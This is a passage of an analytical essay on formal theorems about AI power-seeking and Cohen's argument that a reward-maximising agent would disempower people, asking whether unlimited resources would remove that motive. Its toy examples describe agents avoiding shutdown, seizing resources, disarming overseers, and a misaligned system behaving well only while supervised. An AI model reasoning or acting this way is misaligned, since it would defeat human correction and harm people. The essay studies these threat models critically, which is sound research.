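A reward function might give 0.9 to shutdown, 0.6 to the kitchen, 0.5 to the bedroom and 0.2 to the study. With γ near 1, the robot's return depends almost entirely on where it ends up, so it switches itself off. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of any one room makes the robot go to that room instead. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour the corridor.

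There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four lasting states. Shutdown gets the highest number in 6 of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. The count is the same for any four different numbers, so if the rewards are independent and identically distributed, three in four reward functions favour the corridor. This result requires a γ near 1. At γ = 0 the robot considers only the next step, so it compares shutdown's reward with the corridor's, and each is higher half the time.

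The general theorems use swaps of this kind. Turner and colleagues say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for any given reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements support the claim as oppose it. They prove that, for most reward functions, an agent maximising its average reward over unlimited time will not end up in any one particular lasting state if it could reach others. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possibilities. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

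The theorem applies to more than shutdown. It also implies that a robot would tend not to stay forever on one particular kitchen tile. The robot can cross the tile and move on, but it can never leave the shutdown state, so it has to avoid entering that state at all.

For the proof to cover other discount factors, the region that one action opens up must also contain a copy of the region that the other opens up, and the agent must have no other way into either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments meet this condition. They also describe a case in which heading for the state with more POWER is a detour for most goals. This can happen because POWER is a mean, so large gains for a few goals can raise it.

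### Imperfect planners and trained agents

Real agents rarely find the best policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of optimal planning with a weaker one, that the agent's way of making decisions is **retargetable**. Roughly, this means rearranging the agent's goal can redirect its choice from a smaller set of options to a larger one.

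For example, suppose a clumsy robot ends up in the state with the highest reward 70 per cent of the time and in each of the other three states 10 per cent of the time. If shutdown has the highest reward, the robot will probably switch itself off. For the other three quarters of reward functions, it will probably take the corridor. The proportion is the same as for a perfect planner, because swapping rewards redirects the clumsy robot too. The theorem doesn't apply to a robot with a timer that switches it off at ten o'clock whatever its goal, because that robot isn't retargetable.

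This covers a wide range of systems, because developers usually want a training method they can direct at different tasks. The later theorem also puts a lower bound on the proportion of rearrangements that favour the larger set of options. If n different swaps each redirect the agent, and no two produce the same goal, the proportion is at least n in every n + 1, not counting rearrangements that favour neither side.

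Neither paper covers how training shapes an agent's goal. Engineers choose rewards for a purpose, so the resulting goal is hardly a random draw from all possible goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore counted only the goals for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

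Krakovna and Kramar consider a trained agent in a new situation from which it cannot return to any state it visited in training. The rewards of the states ahead of it made no difference during training, so swapping them gives another goal that fits the training equally well. Suppose there are n states that the agent can reach and keep returning to, and the discount factor γ is high enough for it to expect more than one discounted visit to each. Then at least n/(n + 1) of the fitting goals favour avoiding shutdown.

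With three rooms, the proportion is again at least three in four, but it may be much higher, because Krakovna and Kramar let the agent collect the shutdown reward only once. If the robot can walk straight into any of the rooms and γ = 0.99, staying in a room earns 100 times the discounted reward of a single visit, so shutdown is best only if its reward is more than 100 times that of every room. If the rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is true of one reward function in four million.

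They also assume that no reward is negative. If rewards ranged from −1 to 1, one goal in eight would give all three rooms negative rewards, and the robot would do better to switch off under nearly all of those goals. The proportion of goals that favour survival therefore depends heavily on how the modeller represents shutdown. It depends even more on their stated assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all and that training picks this goal at random from those that fit.

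### What the count leaves out

These models don't require scarcity. The robot would take the corridor for three out of four goals even if its battery never ran down and nobody else lived in the house. If the owner does live there, her behaviour is part of the rules that determine the next state, and she has no goal or POWER of her own. So whether resources are finite or infinite, the theorems give some support to the idea that agents with many different goals would avoid shutdown and keep their options open, but they don't show that such agents would take anything from anyone.

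Turner and colleagues conjecture that, with γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They present this as an extrapolation, and say they do not yet understand formally if, when or why an agent that seeks POWER would disempower others. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner connected the two by adding the premise that resources are limited. This premise is the fourth step of Cohen's argument, and it does not come from the theorems.

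The theorems also average over goals, whereas Cohen's agent has a known goal. It gets a reward of 1 when the camera detects a 1, and no reward if someone switches it off permanently. Shutdown is therefore the worst outcome for this agent, whatever would be true of agents with other goals.

POWER can even be a misleading guide to whether an agent has reason to seek more resources. Suppose the robot is in the kitchen with the paper taped in front of its camera, certain of a reward of 1 at every step. A new door to three more rooms would raise its POWER, because for many other goals one of those rooms would be better than the kitchen. But no room can give this robot more than 1, so it gains nothing from the door. It has a reason to want more resources only if something threatens the camera, and the argument then depends on Cohen and Hutter's claim that more energy can always make the reward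 safer.

### When one player's gain is another's loss

Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Turner mentored, extended POWER to games with several players. Each player has a goal drawn at random and a strategy, which is a rule for choosing actions given that goal. A player's POWER is the reward it could expect from its best response to the other players' strategies, averaged over the goals it might have.

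In a **constant-sum game**, the players' rewards add up to the same total in every outcome. Stavrianos proved that their POWER adds up to at least that total. The sum equals that total if and only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them could do better by changing only their own strategy.

Suppose the robot hides a spare battery in one of two cupboards and the owner searches one of them. Whoever gets the battery scores 1 and the other scores 0. If the robot always hides it on the left and the owner always searches on the right, the robot keeps it and has a POWER of 1. But the owner also has a POWER of 1, because she could get it by searching on the left. The total is 2 because each player's POWER includes what they could gain from the other's mistakes. If both choose at random with equal chances, neither has a mistake to exploit, so each has a POWER of 0.5 and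 the total is 1.

If the robot gets a third cupboard and both sides play their best, its POWER rises to 2/3 and the owner's falls to 1/3. The players now compete, and any increase in one's POWER is a loss for the other. Stavrianos suggests that power becomes scarcer as agents become more skilled and take every opportunity.

The result assumes that the game is constant-sum, which finite resources alone don't guarantee. Suppose the robot and the owner have ten units of charge to divide. If each unit is worth the same to both of them and none goes to waste, the game is constant-sum. If the owner needs three units to cook dinner and has no use for a fourth, the total value depends on how they divide the charge. The total also changes if they fight and damage the battery, so both may have a reason to avoid the fight. A game can also be constant-sum without any physical resource at stake, as chess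 is. The assumption fits best where two parties want opposite things and no compromise would leave both better off than a contest.

At the other extreme, players may share the same goal. If the robot and the owner both get 1 whenever she finds the battery, they can agree on the left cupboard, and each has a POWER of 1. Stavrianos suspected that everyone's POWER would reach its maximum when rewards are identical, but this requires coordination. If both players choose at random, each has a POWER of only 0.5, even though neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

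Tarsney makes a similar point with an example of friends ordering pizza. They are so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking, so in his sense each has absolute power over the order. He expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the exact conditions for future work.

### Which kinds of power do most goals favour?

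The philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals converge, but doubts that power is among them. In work that Tarsney and Thorstad both discuss, he finds that agents may tend to favour keeping their options open, but argues that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. A tendency to preserve options is also different from a tendency to make them as secure as possible. Finally, he warns against making the thesis trivially true by defining "power" as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without any drawback.

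Tarsney replies by defining power without mentioning the agent's goals. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy gives it a *lottery*, a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and a position gives more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available. Tarsney then considers an agent with a randomly generated goal. He assumes that the random process treats all outcomes alike and rules out no goal except indifference among all outcomes.

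Such an agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. If the first position extends the available lotteries in every direction, so that the agent can do better whatever it wants, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or computing capacity may come close to this second case, though he says this takes quite a bit of idealisation. These results are elementary, but they aren't just a matter of definition. In the second case, they imply that the agent would accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position.

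Tarsney's two results also don't settle Gallow's example. Without people, the agent would lose the options that depend on their cooperation and gain the ones they would have blocked. Neither position, with people or without them, contains all the lotteries of the other, so the results don't apply.

He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to a half, leaving the others at one sixth each.

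| Agent's goal | Expected utility if it rules out one outcome | Expected utility if it favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants help reaching the one good outcome. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goal cannot tell which position it will prefer. We do know something about the goal of Cohen's agent. Once it controls its camera, any future in which the camera survives gives it full reward, so it resembles the agent that is easy to please. It would probably seek protection above all, and care much less about being able to bring about many different futures.

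Tarsney's exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for any goal, and a position that comes close is nearly as attractive. An agent has less reason to seek such power if it already expects a good outcome or would have to give up a lot in the attempt. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis predicts little about agents in a world of many competing powers, where even the strongest cannot hope for near-absolute power, but more about an agent with a good chance of getting it.

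### How much power would an agent seek?

Thorstad argues that a tendency to seek some power is far from enough to support the argument for catastrophe. Most people pursue money, but very few seek total and permanent control over humanity, partly because the prospect doesn't appeal to them. The argument needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain instrumental goals so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. He concludes that none of the leading arguments, formal or informal, establishes this claim.

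One of Thorstad's objections is that Turner and colleagues' theorem is about resisting shutdown, not disempowering people. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop an agent that was trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Even an agent that wants to save the whales does better if it keeps running. A defender could answer that resisting shutdown may require disempowering people, because the agent isn't safe as long as they can reach the switch. But how much power it would need depends on the situation. A hidden copy on a distant computer might be enough, or the agent might have to control every power station. The theorem doesn't show how much power is needed, so Thorstad is right that a further argument is required. Cohen and Hutter try to supply one by claiming that the agent's protection is never complete.

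Thorstad's next objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and the rest of the house has three rooms, then with independent rewards and γ near 1, Dreamland contains the best state for 100 in every 103 goals. By the theorem's logic, most agents would choose to enter, so adding a Dreamland would be an easy way to make them safe. If, more plausibly, an agent would value all these states about equally, Dreamland counts as one state and is best for only one goal in four. But then we can no longer predict much about what agents will do from the number of states.

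The natural reply is to count only the differences an agent might care about. Counting one sheep rather than another changes nothing in the outside world, while the states an agent can bring about by staying active differ in many ways that could matter to its goal. This reply is reasonable, and it restores the conclusion for agents with goals about the outside world. But the conclusion then depends on an assumption about the goal, because someone has to judge which differences matter to the agent.

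Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by counting rearranged goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime. That doesn't mean he narrowly escaped becoming a criminal, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. He thinks a capable system with reasonable training could likewise reliably learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

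He supports this with a small test in which he asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. Turner had answered this kind of argument in his thesis, where he argued that an AI may know what people want and still not do it, unless its search for plans aims at what they want. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question shows that it knows the right response, but is weaker evidence of what a system would do with real power and a lot to gain.

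Krakovna and Kramar's theorem partly meets the objection about rearranged goals, because it counts only goals that fit the training. But it still assumes that training picks among those goals at random, which Turner rejected. He cited a neural network trained to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese that always lay near the top right corner of a maze. Countless goals fit that training, including some that would send the mouse to the bottom left in a new maze. In new mazes, the network tended to head for the top right and look for cheese once it was there. Turner had predicted this from what training had reinforced, whereas a random choice among the fitting goals would have made it very unlikely. Krakovna replied that her result doesn't need to predict the particular goal, because avoiding shutdown might be useful for whatever the network had learned to pursue, including the things that training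 had reinforced.

Training might also favour dangerous goals over harmless ones. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with a misaligned goal would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, which would reinforce the misaligned goal. If that is right, the danger doesn't depend on the goal being drawn at random. But the argument assumes a system that already has such a goal and plans around its supervisors, and Thorstad asks how often training would produce one.

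Turner has become much more doubtful about his own theorems. In his thesis he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70 per cent. He now says he regrets the thousands of hours he spent on the power-seeking work. A note at the top of Stavrianos's write-up warns that treating reward functions as goals is a misconception. Turner still considers the theorems informative about agents that make decisions because they care about certain outcomes, but he doubts whether training produces agents like the ones in the theorems.

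In his 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner argued that there is no good evidence that future language models would become an existential risk without anyone directing them towards a large task. He was still worried about people who turn such models into agents and instruct them to carry out large-scale projects. The far-reaching goal then comes from the user's instructions, so the danger doesn't depend on what a randomly chosen goal would favour.

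## What changes if resources are unlimited?

Cohen contrasted finite resources with infinite ones but didn't specify what an infinite resource would be. At least four kinds of supply could count as infinite, and only one of them would end the competition for energy that he expects in a finite world.

### Four kinds of unlimited supply

Suppose the household robot and the oven run on a battery that never goes flat but delivers only one kilowatt. The stock of energy is unlimited but the rate is not, so the robot and the owner can still compete for that kilowatt every evening. Now suppose they use a grid connection that supplies as much power as anyone draws. The rate is now unlimited, but the robot would need more cables to use more power, and the quickest way to get them might be to take the ones that serve the oven.

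A third kind of supply is endless, free and immediate. The robot then doesn't need the owner's energy, but the owner may still need access to the robot's supply. If the supply comes through a single socket, whoever controls the socket can cut off the other. Rivalry over energy disappears only if every party has an endless supply at the same time, as if the robot and the oven each had a free source of power inside.

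A robot that has to wait for an endless supply can still have a strong reason to take what is nearby. Suppose it takes 100 evenings to connect the house to an endless supply. Until then, the house battery can run the robot alone for all 100 evenings, or the robot and the oven for 50. If the robot shares the battery, it gets a reward of 1 each evening for 50 evenings, nothing for the next 50, and then 1 every evening forever. If it keeps the battery for itself, it gets 1 every evening from the start.

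With γ = 0.99, the missed evenings are worth about 24 out of a possible total of 100, so the robot would accept a risk of up to 24 per cent of losing everything in a fight over the battery. With γ = 0.999, the missed evenings are worth about 46, but the total rises to 1,000, so the highest acceptable risk falls to under 5 per cent. A very patient agent that expects an endless supply has little reason to risk losing it over a temporary shortage.

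Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss the physicist Frank Tipler's claim that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They reply that an agent could use the Earth's energy as well as the larger supply elsewhere, so Tipler would have to show that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. They find this implausible, since each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, roughly 10⁸ joules in living matter. By these figures, the living matter holds only as much energy as about ten days of sunlight, so most of the long-term value lies in the land itself.

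This is a good reply if the agent can always use more energy. If it already has all the energy it can use, it would gain nothing by stripping the Earth, even if doing so yielded more energy than it took.

### The Bit Universe with free energy

The following illustration of unlimited resources uses the rules of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy world, though they did not analyse a version with free energy. Their model assumes that all its sets are finite, including the set of resources, so it can represent a supply that always meets the agent's needs but not an infinite one.

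The earlier example had a human region of 1111 with a weight of 0 and another region of 0000 with a weight of 1. The agent could get a utility of at most 2 by sparing the human region and at most 4 by burning it.

If the agent has unlimited free energy at every step, it changes one 0 in the other region at each step and reaches a utility of 4 after four steps, without touching the human region. Burning the human region would leave the utility at 4. It also wouldn't speed up the work, because the rules allow the agent to change only one bit per region at each step. Taking the human bits is now optional, as in Theorem 1. Theorem 2 no longer applies, because the agent can do no better with the human bits than without them.

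A slower source can make the human bits necessary again. Suppose the source supplies one unit of energy at the third step and another at every second step after that.

| Free energy | Time limit | Highest utility if the agent spares the human region | Highest utility if it burns human bits | Burning human bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 | 4 | Required |
| Unlimited at every step | None | 4 | 4 | Optional |
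| One unit every second step | None | 4 | 4 | Optional |
| One unit every second step | Five steps | 3 | 4 | Required |

In the last row, the source supplies only two units before time runs out. If the agent spares the human region, it can burn one bit of the other region and change the remaining three. If it burns two human bits instead, it can change all four bits of the other region, so every best plan burns at least two human bits.

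The slow source alone doesn't have this effect. With no time limit, the agent can wait until the ninth step for its fourth unit and lose no utility, because its utility depends only on the final state. Discounting can replace the time limit. If the agent multiplies its final utility by 0.9 for each step it takes, finishing in five steps using human bits yields 2.36. The best plan that spares the human region yields 1.77, so the agent again does best only by burning human bits.

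When energy was scarce, an agent that cared about the human region burned a region of 1111 if it gave the region a weight below 0.5. With unlimited free energy, the agent leaves the region intact at any weight above 0, because burning a 1 lowers its utility and gains it nothing.

But suppose the region is 0101 because people like it that way. With a weight of w, leaving the pattern alone gives a utility of 4 + 2w, and changing it to 1111 gives 4 + 4w, so any positive weight leads the agent to overwrite the pattern. An agent that didn't care about the region would have at least one best plan that left it alone. In this world, an agent that cares slightly about the wrong feature of the region is more dangerous to the people who live there than an agent that doesn't care about the region.

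### Motives that survive abundance

People can also threaten the agent's reward. Cohen and colleagues wrote in their 2022 paper, in a sentence quoted by Futurism, that one good way for an agent to keep control is to "eliminate potential threats, and use all available energy to secure its computer". Only securing the computer requires the agent to use up energy that people need.

The agent could use free energy to guard its camera against both asteroids and people. Deflecting asteroids would also protect people, but defending the camera against people might restrict or harm them.

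The strength of this motive depends on who has unlimited energy. Suppose only the agent has it, and uses it to build a fortress that reduces the chance of human interference to 1 in 100 million per step. To remove the remaining danger, an agent with γ = 1 − 10⁻⁶ would then accept a risk of about 1 per cent of losing everything. If people have unlimited energy too, they can use it to attack the fortress. If their attacks keep the chance of interference at 1 in 100,000 per step, the agent would accept a risk of about 91 per cent. Unlimited energy for everyone ends the competition for energy, but it could give the agent its strongest reason to disarm people.

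Other goods, such as control over what is in front of the camera, are scarce by nature. The owner wants her score there, and the robot wants a 1. If the robot gets a payoff of 1 when its paper stays in front of the camera and 0 when it comes off, and the owner gets the reverse, the game is constant-sum. Stavrianos's theorem then applies however much electricity the house has. When both play their best, one side can gain POWER only if the other loses it.

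The owner could end this conflict by letting the robot keep its 1s, but then she could no longer use the score to direct its work. The robot would still have an incentive to stop her from changing her mind. An agent whose goal is to be the only one in charge, or to be ahead of everyone else, cannot share that position.

The third motive that remains is a preference about the place where people live, as in the example with 0101. Unlimited resources make this motive more dangerous, because a shortage of energy would otherwise limit how much of the world the agent could rearrange.

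These motives are consistent with Cohen's remark about infinite resources, since Cohen expressed uncertainty and did not claim that people would be safe. In the Bit Universe, too, an indifferent agent with unlimited free energy might or might not burn the human region. According to Slashdot's account of the same interview, Cohen also said that the agent would have "an insatiable appetite for more energy". An unlimited supply would not end that appetite, but the agent might be able to keep acquiring energy without taking anyone else's share.

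### Comparing infinite amounts of reward

If unlimited resources could keep the agent running for ever, it might become unclear what "the most reward" means. The robot that waits 100 evenings for an endless supply gets rewards of 1, 1, 1 and so on for ever if it takes the battery. If it shares, it misses 50 of them. Without discounting, both totals are infinite. As *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out, two infinite values cannot be compared, so the robot cannot use the totals to decide which plan is better.

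The total reward can be finite even without discounting. If the robot has a fixed chance h of permanently losing control at each step, its expected total is 1/h, or a million when h is one in a million. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes other problems with a bounded total, such as one in which the agent can collect a reward only once and every action subtracts from the total. When the total has no bound, researchers compare plans in other ways.

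Discounting is one of them. Another is the long-run average, also called the gain, which is the limit of

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T

as the number of steps T grows. Overtaking compares running totals, and prefers one plan to another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. The three methods give different advice about the battery, especially if taking it might provoke the owner into switching the robot off for good.

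| Method | Taking the battery carries no risk | Taking it carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing all reward |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted total | No ranking | No ranking |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.99 | Take it | Take it |
| Long-run average | Tie | Share it |
| Overtaking | Take it | Share it |

The discounting robot takes the battery in both cases, because the missed evenings are worth much more to it than a 1 in 1,000 risk. Missing any finite number of rewards doesn't change the long-run average. A robot that maximises this average therefore has no reason to take the battery, but it has no reason to spare the owner either if taking it is free of risk. A refinement called bias optimality, which *Decision-Theoretic Planning* also describes, breaks such ties by preferring the plan with the larger total reward over some initial period, and so favours taking the battery.

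Under overtaking, a robot that takes the battery without risk gets 50 rewards ahead of the plan to share and stays ahead. With the risk, it loses one reward in 1,000 on average, so the plan to share permanently overtakes it after 50,000 evenings. An endless future makes the robot cautious about risking its control, but doesn't stop it from taking a nearby resource that nobody can defend.

Overtaking sometimes fails to rank two plans. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) gives an example in which one plan brings rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on forever, and the other brings a single reward of c followed by the same sequence. If c is between 0 and 2, the plan with the higher running total changes at every step, so neither plan overtakes the other.

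One solution, average overtaking, is to average the lead over time. In Jonsson's example, the first plan's average lead is 1 − c, so the second plan is better if c is above 1. If c were the reward for seizing a battery, an agent using average overtaking would seize it whenever c was above 1. An agent maximising its long-run average reward would be indifferent, however large c was. A discounting agent would seize it once c exceeded 2/(1 + γ), which approaches 1 as γ does.

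Jonsson also shows that average overtaking is hard to avoid for an agent that doesn't discount. He starts with five conditions, including that an improvement at any single step counts and that swapping the dates of two rewards makes no difference. If a plan that always chooses the same action in the same state is best by a standard that meets all five conditions, it is also best by average overtaking. The long-run average fails the first condition because it ignores an improvement at a single step.

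A related standard, Blackwell optimality, requires a plan to be best for every discount factor close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) explains that any plan that meets this standard also has the highest long-run average. The reverse doesn't hold, because sharing the battery ties for the highest average, but taking it without risk is better for every γ between 0 and 1. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that the two standards favour the same long-run outcomes for almost all reward functions. Cohen's agent could be an exception, because it gets exactly 1 whenever the camera detects a 1, and "almost all" can exclude reward functions that produce exact ties like this.

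On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen agreed that an agent maximising average reward would behave basically like one maximising the sum. This is plausible for lasting dangers, although reducing such a danger doesn't always raise the average. If the robot's chance of losing control stays at one in a million every evening, it will eventually lose control, and its long-run average reward is 0. The average is still 0 if the chance is cut to one in ten million.

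The average rises above 0 only if the risk of losing control shrinks fast enough to give the robot some chance of keeping control for ever. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 in the first year and halves every year, the robot has about a 99.8 per cent chance of keeping control for ever, which is also its expected average. Halving the risk every year would presumably take more and more equipment, and a finite supply would eventually run out. Unlimited resources could therefore give the robot a reason to keep building that it would not have in a finite world.

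If reward has no upper limit, even the discounted total can be infinite. Suppose an agent's reward grows with the energy it controls and doubles at every step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted reward grows by a factor of 1.8 per step, so the total is infinite. Overtaking can still compare two such plans, and it strongly favours an early start. If seizing the owner's battery puts the agent one doubling ahead, its lead grows for ever, whereas the robot with capped reward never gets more than 50 rewards ahead.

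There may also be no best plan. Suppose cameras are unlimited, adding one has no downside, and each extra camera cuts the risk of losing the reward tenfold. Then one more camera always improves the plan, so no policy has the highest expected reward. If the agent is defined as one that follows such a policy, the definition no longer determines what it would do, which is another reason to share Cohen's uncertainty. Benson-Tilsen and Soares kept their sets finite to avoid problems with infinite collections of strategies, and the guarantee that a Blackwell-optimal plan exists likewise applies to finite numbers of states and actions.

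The table below applies these results to several kinds of goal. Dispossessing people means taking what they live on, the place where they live, or their control over their own affairs. The entries describe only motives, which an agent might not act on if the attempt were too risky.

| Goal | Finite supply | Endless supply, slow or costly to reach | Endless free supply for the agent alone | Endless free supply for everyone |
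|---|---|---|---|---|
| A limited task, with no concern for people | Yes, if it lacks enough for the task | Yes, if it cannot wait | No, taking is optional | No, taking is optional |
| Discounted reward that people could interrupt | Yes, for energy and security | Yes, for energy and security | Yes, for security, unless its defences make people harmless | Yes, for security, and people can attack with more energy |
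| Long-run average reward that people could interrupt | Yes, if this improves its chance of keeping control for ever | Yes for lasting dangers, no for a temporary shortage | Yes, if people remain a lasting danger | Yes, if people remain a lasting danger |
| A particular state of the place where people live | Yes, if people want a different state | Yes, if people want a different state | Yes, if people want a different state | Yes, if people want a different state |
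| Sole control, or a higher position than anyone else | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

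## Are the resources within reach finite?

Cohen expects competition in a world with a finite supply of energy. Whether our world is like that depends on how much energy an agent could collect, how quickly, and from how far away. The answers are very different for the Earth, the solar system and the rest of the universe.

### From the Earth to the edge of reach

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts human energy use at about 12 trillion watts. The Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. The Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so about one part in two billion of its light reaches the Earth.

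Beyond the solar system, the expansion of space limits what an agent could reach. Dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space, accelerates this expansion. In the standard model of cosmology, its density stays constant, and distant galaxies recede so fast that even light sent now will never reach them. Ord calculates that nothing leaving the Earth today can reach a galaxy more than 16.5 billion light years away. He calls the region within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 per cent of those we can observe.

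The universe as a whole may still be infinite, but an agent can use only the part it can reach. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in Nautilus' *Could the Universe Be Finite?* (2023), considers an infinite universe a reasonable default view, but treats it as a separate question whether anything from our galaxy could ever reach infinitely many others.

### How growth exhausts a large supply

These supplies are enormous compared with present human use, but if use grew steadily, it would catch up with them surprisingly soon. At 3 per cent growth a year, energy use doubles about every 23 years.

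| Supply | Watts | Doublings from present human use | Time at 3 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 14 | 330 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ | 45 | 1,050 years |
| Starlight of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 81 | 1,900 years |
| Starlight of the affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 111 | 2,600 years |

The last two rows ignore travel time. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so nobody could collect all its starlight within 1,900 years. A larger supply would not postpone the limit for long. If the Sun were a thousand times as bright, growth of 3 per cent a year would use up its output only about 230 years later.

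This arithmetic applies only if demand keeps growing. If the household robot's camera and computer never needed more than a kilowatt, the Sun's energy would be practically unlimited for them. An agent that always had a use for more energy would face scarcity as its demand grew, and Cohen and Hutter claim that their agent would always have such a use.

Waste heat also limits how much energy machines can use on Earth. Nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If machines released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the planet's absolute temperature would rise by about 19 per cent, or more than 50 °C at the surface. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year from the present human level, it would reach that point in a little over 300 years.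 An agent on Earth therefore could not use unlimited energy without harming people, even if the supply were endless and free.

### How soon could an agent use the rest?

An agent built on Earth would begin with the power stations, factories and computers that people already have. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) explored how fast a civilisation with advanced automation could expand from there. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines mine the planet and launch the material into space, where it becomes solar collectors that power more mining. They assume that each batch of material takes five years to process and that a tenth of the available energy goes into lifting material off the planet. On these assumptions, the machines dismantle Mercury in 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

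The finished collectors would surround the Sun. Six hours of its output would be enough to launch about 1.5 billion probes at 80 per cent of the speed of light, two for each of about 760 million galaxies. Each probe would carry a 30-gram self-copying machine. With 500-tonne machines, which Armstrong and Sandberg consider a safe upper limit, the launches would require 11,400 years of the Sun's output. They expect the necessary self-copying machines and artificial intelligence to be possible within the next few millennia.

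The blogger thequantummilkman objects in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that the 31-year figure ignores waste heat. Towards the end, the plan sends so much energy to Mercury that the launch equipment would melt. If the surface had to stay below about 2,000 kelvin, roughly where the planet's rock and iron melt, it could radiate only about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts. Taking Mercury apart would then take about 850 years, even if half the energy went into lifting material. But if the collectors could be a hundred times thinner, a hundredth of Mercury's mass would be enough, and lifting that much at the same temperature would take only about 14 years.

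The plan needs very little energy to begin. About 9 billion watts of sunlight would fall on the first square kilometre of panels, less than a thousandth of the power people use now. An agent that could land such equipment on Mercury would have little need for the Earth's energy. But it would first need rockets, factories and enough time without interference. Until then it would draw on the same electricity, land and industry as people do. Competition over energy therefore matters most in the near term, when the agent has the fewest alternatives.

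The shrinking of the affectable universe gives an agent hardly any reason to hurry. Ord estimates that a year's delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of what is now reachable, so he notes that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by even that much. The patient agent from the earlier examples, with γ = 1 − 10⁻⁶ per day, discounts a reward by about 0.04 per cent for each year of delay, nearly two million times the proportion lost to cosmic expansion. If such an agent rushed, it would be because of its discount factor or a threat to its reward.

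### How much computing can finite energy buy?

An agent's computer also needs energy, and physics sets a minimum for part of what it does. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information requires at least

E = kT ln 2,

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 2.7 kelvin, the present temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, it is about 110 times less. A fixed stock of energy can therefore pay for only so many erasures at a given temperature, but a colder computer gets more out of it.

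As the universe expands, this background radiation cools. In the standard model, the temperature falls to about 10⁻³⁰ kelvin after 1.4 trillion years and then stays there, because accelerating expansion creates a horizon that emits faint radiation. A joule saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used today. Ord cautions that perhaps no hardware could work at such temperatures, and notes that other researchers have questioned waiting. If waiting did work, an agent that wanted as much computation as possible might use very little energy now. This wouldn't help people if the agent took the energy anyway and stored it.

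Such an agent might also want to gather matter before cosmic expansion carried it away. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) estimates that gathering the reachable matter would use up all but 35 per cent of it, or all but 7.7 per cent if the colonies had spread at the speed of light.

Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. A computer that never discards an intermediate result can in principle use arbitrarily little energy per step, provided it runs slowly enough and stays in thermal contact with its surroundings. But it will eventually fill its memory and have to erase something.

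### Could computation go on for ever?

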